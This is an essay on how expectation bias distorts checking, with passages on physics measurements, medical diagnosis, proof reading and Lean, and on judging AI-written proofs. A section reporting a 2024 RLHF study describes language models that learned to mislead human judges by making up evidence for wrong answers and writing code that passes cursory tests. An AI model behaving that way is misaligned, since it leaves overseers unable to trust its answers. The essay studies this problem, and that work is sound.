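Suppose the true value is 100, but everyone expects 96. A team's analysis contains two mistakes, one that raises the result by 4 and one that lowers it by 4, so the first result is 100. The team thinks this is too high and looks for a mistake. If they find the one that raises the result, they correct the figure to 96 and publish it, replacing a right answer with a wrong one. If they had found the other mistake first, they would have got 104 and kept looking.

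Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes how expectation may have biased a measurement by Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas. In 1915 they measured the electron's g-factor, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. Their model predicted 1, and they got 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. The historian Peter Galison suspects that Einstein and de Haas corrected the errors that made *g* too high and left the ones that made it too low.

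Sometimes the uncorrected mistakes are still visible. Ernest Nichols and Gordon Hull made the first precise measurement of the pressure of light, and their result agreed with theory to within 1 per cent. Others later found that they had used the wrong kind of logarithm in places and mixed up several units. Correcting these mistakes raised the disagreement to 10 per cent. Jeng thinks Nichols and Hull would have checked their arithmetic more carefully if the mistakes had pushed the result away from the theory.

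When experimenters expect a particular result, their measurements can also agree too closely. Laboratories that compared two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, knew that the ratio should be 1. Given the errors they reported, their results had only a 1 in 200 chance of clustering so tightly around 1. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, found a similar pattern in measurements of the ratio between the lifetimes of two kinds of B meson, a short-lived particle. Random error would produce agreement that close only 1.5 per cent of the time. We can't tell from either figure whether any particular laboratory went wrong.

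### The electron's charge after Millikan

Richard Feynman told the best-known story about this bias. The American physicist Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops move between metal plates, and his answer was slightly too low. Feynman said that the next published value was a little higher than Millikan's, the next a little higher than that, and so on until the numbers settled. He said this happened because physicists looked for reasons to reject results far above Millikan's and checked results close to his less carefully.

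SciPython's blog post *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) tests the story by collecting published values. Some of them are below, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.6022.

| Year | Experimenters | Method | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.592 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.592 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.599 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.603 |
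| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.602 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.585 |

The X-ray values of 1928, 1929 and 1931 rise as Feynman described. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) repeats his account, lists the same three values, and attributes a delay of "multiple decades" to Millikan's overconfident error estimate. But the rise took three years, went slightly past the modern value, and was a jump between methods rather than a long series of small steps.

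The new method measured *e* indirectly. Physicists used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal, which gave them *N*, the number of atoms in a mole. They also knew *F*, the charge that deposits a mole of silver from a solution. Each silver ion carries one unit of charge, *e*, so *e* = *F*/*N*. Physicists openly discussed the conflict with Millikan's value. DavePhD, a contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, quotes a 1935 review article that discussed two rival values more than 7 parts in 1,000 apart.

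*Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, from the US standards institute NIST, traces the discrepancy to Millikan's value for the viscosity of air. That value came almost entirely from one of his students, who had made a subtle experimental error. An oil-drop experimenter uses the viscosity twice, first to get a drop's size from how fast it falls and then to get the charge from the size and speed. The charge therefore varies as the viscosity to the power 3/2, so a viscosity 0.4 per cent too low makes the charge 0.6 per cent too low, about 15 times the uncertainty Millikan had stated. When physicists put a correct viscosity into his data, the oil-drop and X-ray values agreed.

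Feynman could still be partly right. Wadlund's X-ray method didn't depend on the viscosity of air, yet his result matched Millikan's, which was below the true value by about four times Wadlund's stated uncertainty. He may have stopped checking when he reached Millikan's number, or he may have made an ordinary mistake. SciPython counts only two measurements by other methods that look tied to Millikan's value, and the error range of one of them includes the modern value. Published numbers also can't show what people threw away. The clearest evidence of selection concerns Millikan himself. He wrote that his paper covered every drop from 60 consecutive days, but his notebooks show that he had left some out, a few because their charge was too far from the value he believed was right.

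### Hiding the answer

Blind analysis keeps physicists from stopping at the expected answer, because they can't see the answer while they work. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, recommended it to other sciences in the journal *Nature*. With a hidden offset, it works like this:

1. A computer program, or someone outside the team, picks a secret number and adds it to the result. In the example above the number might be −7.3, so the team sees 92.7 instead of 100.
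2. The team chooses its methods, looks for bugs and estimates its errors. It can still compare one half of the data with the other, because both contain the same offset.
3. When the team removes the mistake that raised the result by 4, the figure drops to 88.7. Nobody can tell that the real result now matches the expected 96, so nobody has a reason to stop.
4. The team agrees that it is confident enough to publish whatever comes out.
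5. Someone reveals the secret number. The team may do more analysis afterwards but labels it "post-blind", because it now knows which choices help.

Physicists searching for a rare particle decay also use this method to hide the region of the data where the decay would appear until they have settled how to recognise it. In 1933 Frank Dunnington kept himself from knowing the exact angle he needed to calculate the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He asked his machinist to pick an angle near 340 degrees, and he measured it only when he was ready to publish.

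In a passage that Christensen quotes, MacCoun and Perlmutter compare this with preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis in advance. Researchers can't foresee every decision or programming bug, so they have to deal with the unforeseen ones while knowing how each choice affects the result. An analysis can involve many such choices. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and the estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very large effect. A single team that can see its result could reach many of those conclusions with defensible methods.

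William Fairbank's group was looking for free quarks, which would carry a third of an electron's charge, and measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 on three metal spheres. Other laboratories found no free quarks, so the group blinded its analysis by adding a secret random offset to the raw data and repeated the calculations. The results changed to +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted neither quarks nor any other major theory.

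Large experiments now use several layers of blinding. A team at Fermilab measured how the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, differs from a simple prediction, with an uncertainty of 127 parts in a billion. According to *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026), the experiment's master clock ran at a secret frequency within a range of 50 parts in a million, about 400 times the final uncertainty. Each analysis group also had its own secret offset. Shortly before the end, the groups switched to a shared offset to compare results. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025) reports that this exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses, amounting to a few parts in a billion. The groups fixed them without knowing whether the fixes moved the answer towards the theory.

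Not all physicists think blinding is worth the trouble. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, points out that Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman, whose review made the case for blinding, admitted they could not say conclusively whether bias had affected past measurements. They had shown that old results for several quantities lay closer to the averages of their day than to today's values. But the jumps to new values came with big improvements in accuracy, which suggests a change of technique, and a flaw common to all the old instruments could produce the same pattern, as happened with the oil-drop measurements of the electron's charge. Golub also thinks blinding makes it harder to find unexpected errors. The KTeV team at Fermilab had hidden both the sign and the size of its result, and had to reveal the sign early to study its errors properly.

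Even if Millikan had blinded his analysis with a secret offset and followed the procedure perfectly, he would still have used his student's value for the viscosity of air and got the same wrong charge. The error came to light only through a method that didn't depend on that viscosity. No one knows how much error blinding prevents in practice. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that researchers should test blind analysis like any other treatment, including its drawbacks.

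### Does slowing down repair a wrong first impression?

Doctors cannot hide a diagnosis from themselves, so the usual advice to them is to slow down and think again. Geoffrey Norman, Sandra Monteiro and colleagues tested this advice in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014). They gave 20 written cases to 204 Canadian residents (doctors in specialist training). They told some to work as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and others to be careful, thorough and reflective. The reflective group spent about 89 seconds on each case and the quick group about 69, but both got about 45 per cent of the cases right.

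In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (2015), Monteiro and others had 47 residents diagnose 16 cases and then let them revise any diagnosis they chose. The residents revised few, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

The psychologist Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues in Rotterdam have had better results with a fixed procedure. Suppose a doctor's first thought about a breathless patient with chest pain is pneumonia. The doctor then has to:

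1. list the findings that support pneumonia, such as a slight fever;
2. list the findings that speak against it, such as clear lungs;
3. list what pneumonia should have produced but didn't, such as a cough;
4. name other possible diagnoses, such as a blood clot in the lung, and make the same three lists for each;
5. rank the diagnoses.

A swollen calf is easy to ignore when a doctor is thinking about pneumonia, but it counts as evidence once the doctor also considers a clot. In a 2008 experiment with 42 residents, this kind of reflection improved diagnoses of complex cases and made no difference to simple ones.

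In a 2010 experiment designed to mislead participants, 36 residents assessed some diagnoses and then quickly diagnosed new cases, four of which resembled the earlier ones but had different causes. Second-year residents averaged 1.55 out of 4 on these lookalikes, compared with 2.19 on four other cases. First-year residents didn't show this drop, perhaps because they had seen too few real patients for the resemblance to mean much to them. Both groups did better when they went through the lookalikes again with the structured procedure.

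The studies are compatible because they gave doctors different instructions and different cases. A doctor who hears only "be careful" can spend the extra 20 seconds rereading the case with the first diagnosis still in mind, just as the chess players kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. The procedure makes the doctor look for evidence against that diagnosis. Mamede's cases were also designed to be hard or misleading, so the residents often knew enough to recover from a wrong start. The 2010 experiment had no group that simply read the lookalikes a second time, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the lists. Monteiro's residents gained little from an unguided second look, which suggests that the lists matter, though the cases in that study were different.

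Reflection also can't supply missing knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that pneumonia usually brings a cough won't notice when the cough is missing. Kathryn Lambe and colleagues tested guided reflection with medical students in 2018 and found no effect on accuracy.

### How mathematicians judge a proof

Mathematicians do not always check each step of a proof by deduction, even though having every step on the page should make a proof easier to check than a diagnosis. In a 2008 study, the mathematics educator Keith Weber watched eight mathematicians think aloud as they judged arguments in number theory. They worked through many steps by deduction but sometimes accepted a step after trying it on a few numbers. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos later interviewed nine mathematicians about how they read published proofs. Some read line by line, some broke a proof into large parts and studied how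 those fit together, and some trusted a proof because other mathematicians had already read it.

People's accounts of how they read may be wrong, so Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded eye movements. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates judged short proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on the formulas than the mathematicians did. The mathematicians moved back and forth between lines more often, apparently looking for the unstated reason why one line follows from another. Inglis and Alcock saw no sign that mathematicians skim a proof for its structure before reading the details, as some say they do. Weber and Mejía-Ramos disputed that interpretation. A proof of a few lines also leaves little to skim, and people may well read a fifty-page paper differently.

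Inglis, Alcock, Weber and Mejía-Ramos then worked together on *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013). They asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short calculus argument was a valid proof that the integral of 1/*x* is ln *x* + *c*. It runs roughly like this. For every power *k* except −1,

∫ *x*ᵏ d*x* = (*x*ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(*k* + 1) + *c*.

As *k* approaches −1, *x*ᵏ on the left approaches 1/*x* and the fraction on the right approaches ln *x*, so the integral of 1/*x* is ln *x* + *c*.

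About 73 per cent called the proof invalid and 27 per cent called it valid. The usual objection is that the proof assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which is not always true. For example, a rectangle of width 1/*n* and height *n*, standing just to the right of zero, has area 1 for every *n*. As *n* grows, the rectangle narrows and the height at any fixed point eventually drops to zero and stays there, so the limit has area 0. The assumption does hold in the calculus argument, because between 1 and any fixed *x* the powers approach 1/*x* at all points together.

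Most of the mathematicians who accepted the proof kept their verdict when the researchers showed them the objection, so they had not simply overlooked it. Applied mathematicians accepted the proof more often than pure mathematicians did. The disagreement seems to be mostly about how much a proof may leave to the reader, so two competent referees can reach opposite conclusions about the same page without either misreading it.

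### Wrong proofs of true theorems

Whatever we think of that argument, its conclusion is true. Published proofs with worse gaps often have true conclusions too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a case it didn't cover. Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved, with a computer's help, that four are enough, as Kempe had claimed.

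The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota told a similar story about David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his time. The editors of Hilbert's collected works hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct his mistakes. She found a great many, and the job took three years. She could repair all but one of the papers without any major change to a theorem. The exception claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, which mathematicians now know can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms. Rota liked a good anecdote, so he may have embellished the details.

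Many theorems turn out to be true even after a fatal gap is found in their proofs, which suggests that mathematicians had other good evidence for them, from examples, analogies and a feel for the subject. But the share of theorems that survive overestimates how reliable mathematical intuition is, because false statements are more likely to be caught before publication. Suppose mathematicians write 100 flawed proofs, 70 of true statements and 30 of false ones. Checking against known examples might stop 20 of the 30 proofs of false statements. True statements have no counterexamples, so perhaps 60 of the 70 proofs of them are published. Then 60 of the 70 published proofs, or 86 per cent, have true conclusions, although intuition was right only 70 per cent of the time. A flawed proof may also be evidence for its theorem if it contains most of a sound proof, as Kempe's did.

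Proofs of false theorems are more dangerous, because other people build on them. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about the abstract description of shapes. Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that it was false, but he did not identify the faulty step in the proof, and Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until 2013. He later wrote that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail". Like the physicists, mathematicians check less carefully when they expect a result to be right, and here that expectation comes from the author's reputation.

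Intuition can catch a false theorem when line-by-line checking fails. Lipton tells of an expert in analysis who received a proof of a theorem that seemed too surprising to be true. He spent hours on it and found nothing wrong. He still didn't believe it, so he looked again and found that the proof used a lemma, correctly quoted from a famous textbook, in which a misprint had swapped "open" and "closed". Lipton warns that this story may be an urban legend, but he vouches for another from his own career, in which he lost months of work because a published theorem turned out to have a bug.

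### Scholze's theorem in Lean

Peter Scholze, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2018, could not settle his doubts about one of his own proofs by asking colleagues. He had spent much of 2019 proving a theorem on which he and Dustin Clausen hoped to rebuild part of analysis. Study groups around the world were working through the new theory, but as far as he knew, none had reached this proof. In December 2020 he admitted to "small lingering doubts" on Kevin Buzzard's blog and challenged people to check the theorem with a proof assistant, software that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language.

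A group led by Johan Commelin took this on in Lean, one such program. They had to write out every definition and inference, including those that mathematicians would call obvious in a paper. By the end of May 2021 they had verified the part that worried Scholze most, and in July 2022 they finished the whole theorem, confirming that the argument was sound. Scholze said that his difficulty had been keeping all the objects in the proof in mind at once, and he thought other readers had the same problem. Lean keeps track of all the objects, and it checks expected steps as strictly as surprising ones. Scholze also learned from the work that his proof didn't need one piece of advanced mathematics, which Commelin had found a way to avoid.

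Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, but writes "for every number *N* there is a prime *p* such that *p* + 2 is also prime", forgetting to require that *p* be larger than *N*. Lean will accept a proof that uses *p* = 3 for every *N*, since 3 and 5 are both prime. That proof is valid, but it doesn't prove the twin prime conjecture. A number theorist would suspect a mistake at once because the proof is far too short, and this suspicion is equally useful when an AI system wrote the proof.

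Definitions can cause the same trouble less visibly. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0 because there are no negative numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0 instead of an error. These conventions are harmless to people who know about them, but if someone uses subtraction carelessly, their statement may mean something they didn't intend. Scholze's theorem depends on long chains of definitions, any of which could have been subtly wrong. Commelin's group therefore added examples to the project, proving in Lean that the formal objects have properties mathematicians expect of the real ones. Lean could check those proofs, but the mathematicians had to decide which properties to test and how many were enough.

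## How well do people judge AI answers they cannot check at once?

A number theorist distrusts a two-line proof of the twin prime conjecture because short proofs of famous conjectures have nearly always turned out to be wrong. Experts learn many such cues by reading other people's work. In 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy got a letter full of formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras he had never heard of. Hardy could not prove some of them, but he concluded, correctly, that they must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them.

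Hardy's argument relies on the fact that a person able to invent false formulas that good could probably have found true ones instead. Similarly, students acquire fluent prose, correct notation and a confident tone slowly, along with knowledge of the subject, so a busy referee could use these cues to guess whether a proof was worth reading. A language model can write fluently and confidently whether its answer is right or wrong, so these cues are now much less valid.

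Bad writing can also lead experts to reject correct answers. Some of the most important AI proofs of 2026 are probably correct, but they are so badly written that experts would normally have thrown them away.

Mathematicians could learn new cues, but the conditions for learning them are poor. Checking whether a long AI proof is right takes days or weeks, and by the time the check is done, a newer model with different weaknesses may have replaced the one that wrote it.

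### An amateur's letter as evidence

Matt von Hippel, a former particle physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons, judges some AI-assisted work without looking at the physics. After he wrote on the AI company Anthropic's science blog about a physics problem that its software had solved, readers began sending him breakthroughs of their own. He replied on his blog with a post titled "Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong".

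He reasons as follows:

1. Physicists are so specialised that only a few people can evaluate any given idea.
2. Those people are easy to find, because they write the papers on the subject.
3. Someone who writes to von Hippel, who has left research, probably hasn't read those papers.
4. Someone who hasn't read the papers can't tell whether the AI's answer makes sense, and has more likely been taken in by nonsense.

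This filter will reject some true results, and how many depends on who can produce them. Suppose von Hippel hears of 1,000 claimed breakthroughs by amateurs, of which 10 are right. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the amateurs who are wrong write to him instead of a specialist, but only 30 per cent of those who are right do. If he ignores all these letters, he discards 792 wrong results and 3 right ones, which seems reasonable given the time he saves.

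Now suppose that AI systems improve until 200 of the 1,000 results are right. An amateur no longer needs to know the field to get a right result, so perhaps 70 per cent of the senders who are right also write to the wrong person. The same rule then discards 640 wrong results and 140 right ones, which is most of the right results and almost a fifth of the letters he ignores. The sender's ignorance is good evidence that a result is wrong only as long as the sender has to supply some of the expertise.

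Von Hippel tells people to take their work to someone who publishes on the subject, and says that as a journalist he would have to ask such a person anyway. He doesn't claim his rule settles whether a result is true. Anthropic's physics result didn't depend on such a filter. Von Hippel had publicly set the problem as a challenge, and he says the company happened to choose one whose answer was particularly easy to verify. Another group, with much less help from AI, got most of the same result at about the same time.

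### Training on human approval

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training also makes wrong answers harder to spot. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer, which was either a response to a question about a long text or a program written to solve a set problem. The researchers already knew which answers were right.

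Training the models led judges to approve more answers but did not make the models more accurate. The judges accepted 41 per cent of the wrong answers about texts before the training and 65 per cent after it. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 per cent. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, they had learned to select or make up evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed the simple tests a person would try in a few minutes.

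This makes the judges' approval weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the judges accept 90 per cent of the right ones. The share of accepted answers about texts that are right would fall from about 69 per cent before training to 58 per cent after it, although the judges would accept more answers overall.

The models in that experiment were far weaker than those of 2026, and judges with more time would probably have caught more mistakes. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to spot.

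An AI system can persuade people without misleading them, since a good argument for a true claim also persuades. But if it can argue well for almost anything, a judge who finds its argument convincing has learned little about whether the conclusion is true.

Judges should do better on questions they have worked on themselves. Suppose two researchers have answered a question but not yet published their work, and an AI system writes a paper on the same question. The researchers can compare the paper with what they have learned, whereas Wen's judges had only minutes to judge unfamiliar material. But the researchers may judge the paper too harshly if its approach differs from theirs.

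### A suggestion that could be checked by hand

In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a successful collaboration with an AI model. He and Freek Witteveen were studying proofs that consist of a quantum state. A verifier measures the state and should nearly always accept it if the claim is true. They wanted to show that a known method for reducing the chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim was the best possible of its kind.

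For this, Aaronson and Witteveen had to study a matrix *E*(*θ*), a large table of numbers that changes with a variable *θ*. Its behaviour depends on its eigenvalues, the numbers *λ*₁, *λ*₂, …. They needed to show that the largest eigenvalue could not start near 0 and then spend a long time extremely close to 1.

Aaronson asked OpenAI's GPT-5. After five minutes it gave an answer that was "confident, plausible-looking, and (I could tell) wrong". He explained how he knew, and got a better answer. After a few more rounds, within half an hour, the model suggested looking at

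Tr[(*I* − *E*(*θ*))⁻¹] = Σ 1/(1 − *λ*ᵢ(*θ*)),

where *I* is the identity matrix and Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal.

The sum of 1/(1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ becomes very large when the largest eigenvalue is very close to 1. If the eigenvalues are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the sum is 1.25 + 2 + 10 = 13.25. If the largest rises to 0.999999, the sum jumps to about a million. The sum is also a ratio of two functions of *θ* with limited degree, because the standard formula for inverting a matrix divides one set of polynomials in its entries by another. Mathematicians know limits on how such functions can grow, and these limits restrict how long the largest eigenvalue can stay very close to 1. Aaronson and Witteveen checked, without any help from AI, that the idea worked.

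Aaronson could therefore use his intuition to reject bad answers quickly, which it does well, and he didn't need it to accept the good one. He also didn't claim that the idea was deep. Readers pointed out that similar functions are standard in random matrix theory, and he agreed that the idea should have been obvious to him. One reader, Phillip Harris, suggested the determinant of *I* − *E*(*θ*), which is the product of the terms 1 − *λ*ᵢ. Aaronson thought this simplified the argument and solved one of the paper's open problems, though he was still checking the details.

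Sam Hopkins commented that most of his exchanges with AI began like Aaronson's but ended with arguments whose hidden mistakes took a long time to find. Aaronson had asked for a single step that was hard to think of but easy to check. A long argument takes much more work to check, and repeated exchanges with the AI can easily make it more convincing without making it correct.

In the same discussion, Geoffrey Irving described making a conceptual mistake in a calculation, noticing it and starting again. He then put the question to GPT-5, which made the same mistake and got the same wrong result. If he hadn't already found the error, the agreement would have reassured him. Models learn from what people write, so their mistakes are not always independent of a mathematician's.

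### Open problems and known answers

A mathematician can also judge an AI proof correctly and still be wrong about whether the result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Weil had relied on a website where Thomas Bloom tracks these problems. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The search was useful and no proof was at fault, but Weil had mistaken published solutions for new ones.

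First Proof, a test in early 2026, avoided this confusion by using ten research problems that their authors had already solved. An AI system had to produce a complete argument in a specialised field, not just a number as in the AIME. OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model and published the attempts. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Even someone who knows a solution has to check a different proof of the same statement from the beginning.

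In May 2026 OpenAI announced a result that settled an open problem. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 by 100 points has 19,800 such pairs if neighbouring points are one unit apart. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, the same grid has 56,248, because two points are a unit apart when they are five steps apart in a straight line, or three steps one way and four the other (3² + 4² = 5²). Erdős conjectured that even in the best arrangements, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's model found that in some arrangements it grows faster than he conjectured.

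OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company found the counterexample while evaluating an unreleased model. After the episode with Weil, mathematicians had good reason to be sceptical. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that nine mathematicians received the counterexample and that Bloom, who had corrected the earlier claim, put his name to a paper verifying it. *Erdos90*, by the programmer behind the GitHub account plby, gives a formal proof in Lean, the proof assistant that Scholze's colleagues used, so software has checked the argument separately.

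### A proof that almost nobody can read

The order was reversed for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that a singularity can form in finite time, so the flow doesn't always stay smooth. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI says this establishes statements C and D of the official problem, which cover infinite space and a repeating box. Either would settle the question.

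About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Writing the proof in Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. The written version is 166 pages long, and experts disliked it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a rival solution, called it "a terribly written paper". Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine.

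By the old cues, these are signs of a bad proof. But the Lean code had compiled, so few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong. Gómez-Serrano said there seemed to be a consensus on this. The experts set aside their impression of the text and trusted a check that didn't depend on it.

But in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the proof in the Lean code doesn't correspond to the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) explains that the code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the paper does, for example in an estimate in Lemma 8.6.

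Suppose a paper claims that if a function *f* always lies between −1 and 1, then *f*(*x*) and *f*(0) never differ by more than the distance from 0 to *x*. The Lean code proves this only for functions whose slope also lies between −1 and 1. The paper's broader claim is false, because sin(10*x*) rises from 0 to 0.84 by the time *x* reaches 0.1. The paper needs only a small correction if its later steps apply the claim only to functions with slopes in that range. If they apply it to steeper functions, the paper's argument fails, even though every line of the code is valid.

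Hansen thinks the problem probably isn't fatal. He believes the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the final statement in Lean is the right one, the theorem is true regardless of any errors in the paper. But anyone who learns the method from the paper may be learning an argument that nobody has verified.

Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported in October that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, considered the problem "apparently" solved but said the proof still had to be analysed and verified. The institute's rules provide for a long evaluation.

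A later claim by OpenAI shows that a formal proof can also match its paper and still fall short of the announcement. On 26 October the company said it had proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, and called this part of another Millennium problem. A committee of physicists first kept the 1,147-page proof private, then released the Lean code with an assessment. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes. He added in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee mostly checked whether the code agrees with the text. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole effort, but readers can test his objection about existence by comparing the theorem with the official description, without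 following the proof.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

Many experts can study one famous proof, but on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that each result cost, on average, about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

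OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations among the reasons. Accounts differ on who found the mistakes. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts had detected the error behind the withdrawals.

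By the end of November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to figures from the repository that Infobae cited on 29 November. OpenAI had promised to add more, so the share may have risen since. For the results with formal proofs, reviewers mainly still need to check that the formal statement expresses the claim in the manuscript and that the manuscript's own argument matches the code. The Navier–Stokes case shows why these checks are necessary.

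The other results, more than half, had no formal proof. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about 50 per cent without full verification, and the company warns that some of them could have problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. An advisory group of mathematicians helped OpenAI plan the release but said that its involvement did not amount to validating the results.

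Experts' first impressions don't help much in sorting the second group. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. In The Conversation's *Matematicalipse*, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He couldn't understand the paper and said that as a journal editor he would have sent it straight to the bin.

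These are judgments about writing. They would be good reasons to reject a human author's paper, because a person who understands a proof can usually explain it to a specialist. For these manuscripts, they show only that reading will take a lot of work. Lee also asked OpenAI's own ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the prominent results, and received the answer that it was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. But that was a quick AI answer too, and would need the same checking.

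The three withdrawals count only mistakes that someone found within a day, so they don't give an error rate. The number of problems the model tried is more informative. If it solved 336 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but false proof for 1 per cent of the rest, it would have produced about 37 false results, or a tenth of the 372 that OpenAI released. The real figures could be much better or worse.

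A judge's small mistakes matter even more when the success rate is lower. Von Hippel reports that when someone at Anthropic set an internal model to work on the Riemann hypothesis, none of some six hundred attempts proved it, and only one produced a valuable partial result. It showed that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function behave as the hypothesis says, up from 41.6 per cent. A judge who went by first impressions and wrongly accepted one bad attempt in a hundred would have accepted about six false results along with the true one.

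Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems that its model failed to solve. To estimate how many of the unchecked manuscripts are wrong, mathematicians would also need to know how often the model wrote a proof that looked finished but failed when checked.

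## Can knowledge that an AI learned from examples be verified by argument?

OpenAI's manuscripts at least contain arguments that a patient specialist can work through. An AI system may give an answer without having any such argument, because it learned from examples, as Eichenlaub learned his rule about floating bodies. In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe how this obstructed a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They assume there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and generalising from data, and their method could check only the first.

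Human experts have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in far more answers than they could defend, in a reasonable time, with an argument that a layperson can check step by step. The expert thinks with concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust those concepts only because they have worked in many earlier cases. Nobody has counted such answers, but the trough problem is a small example. Eichenlaub answered it in one second, but deriving the answer took five steps, and a layperson might also want arguments for Archimedes' principle and the law of fluid pressure.

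### Debates about icebergs and trains

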